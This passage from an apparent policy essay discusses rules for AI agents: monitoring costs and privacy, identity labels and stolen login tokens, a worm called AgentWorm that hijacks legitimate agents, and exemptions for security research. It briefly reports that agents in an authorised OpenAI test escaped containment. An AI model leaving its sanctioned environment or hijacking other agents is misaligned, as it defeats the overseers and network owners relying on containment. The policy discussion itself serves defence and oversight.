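Anyone monitoring OpenAI's agents while they ran in July would have had plenty to detect. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board, according to METR's findings as reported by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, recommended that companies also preserve agents' written reasoning so that investigators can follow what the agents did.

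A company that lets agents work on its network needs to know which activity comes from them and who is responsible. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give NIST, the US standards agency, a year to write standards for this, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

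Labels could help even though no criminal will label a worm correctly, because unlabelled activity would stand out more if legitimate agents identified themselves. However, an attacker who obtains an agent's login token can pose as that agent. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, leaked about 1.5 million such tokens in early 2026 because of a badly configured database, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. AgentWorm would not need a stolen token, because it takes over an agent that already has a valid identity.

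Monitoring uses computing power, about 20 per cent extra for the activity that OpenAI now watches. It can also be intrusive, because an agent that handles someone's email leaves a record full of that person's correspondence. A rule requiring detailed logs of everything would therefore create new collections of private data for attackers to steal. A more sensible rule would require close monitoring of agents that can run commands or reach other organisations' systems, and only light records for an agent that sorts a calendar.

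These rules would apply to people who might obey them, which a new definition would not. They would reduce the risk of accidental intrusions and make it harder for malware to hijack legitimate agents. Defending against a worm that brings its own model would also require ordinary measures, such as dividing a network into segments.

### Leaving room for security research

Most of what the public knows about autonomous malware comes from people who built it to study it. A ban on making self-spreading agents would have prevented the Toronto experiment, and a strict duty on anyone who develops an agent able to hack would cover companies that clients hire to break into their systems and find weaknesses. Bailey helped write the policies that moved the Justice Department away from prosecuting good-faith security research, but a later administration could change them without Congress's approval.

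The Budapest Convention offers a better model because its rule on hacking tools exempts authorised testing, and new rules on agents could include a similar exemption. But OpenAI's test was also authorised until the models left it. The exemption should therefore protect people who build a dangerous agent and test it on machines whose owners have agreed, but it should not excuse them from containing the agent properly or paying for any damage if it gets out.
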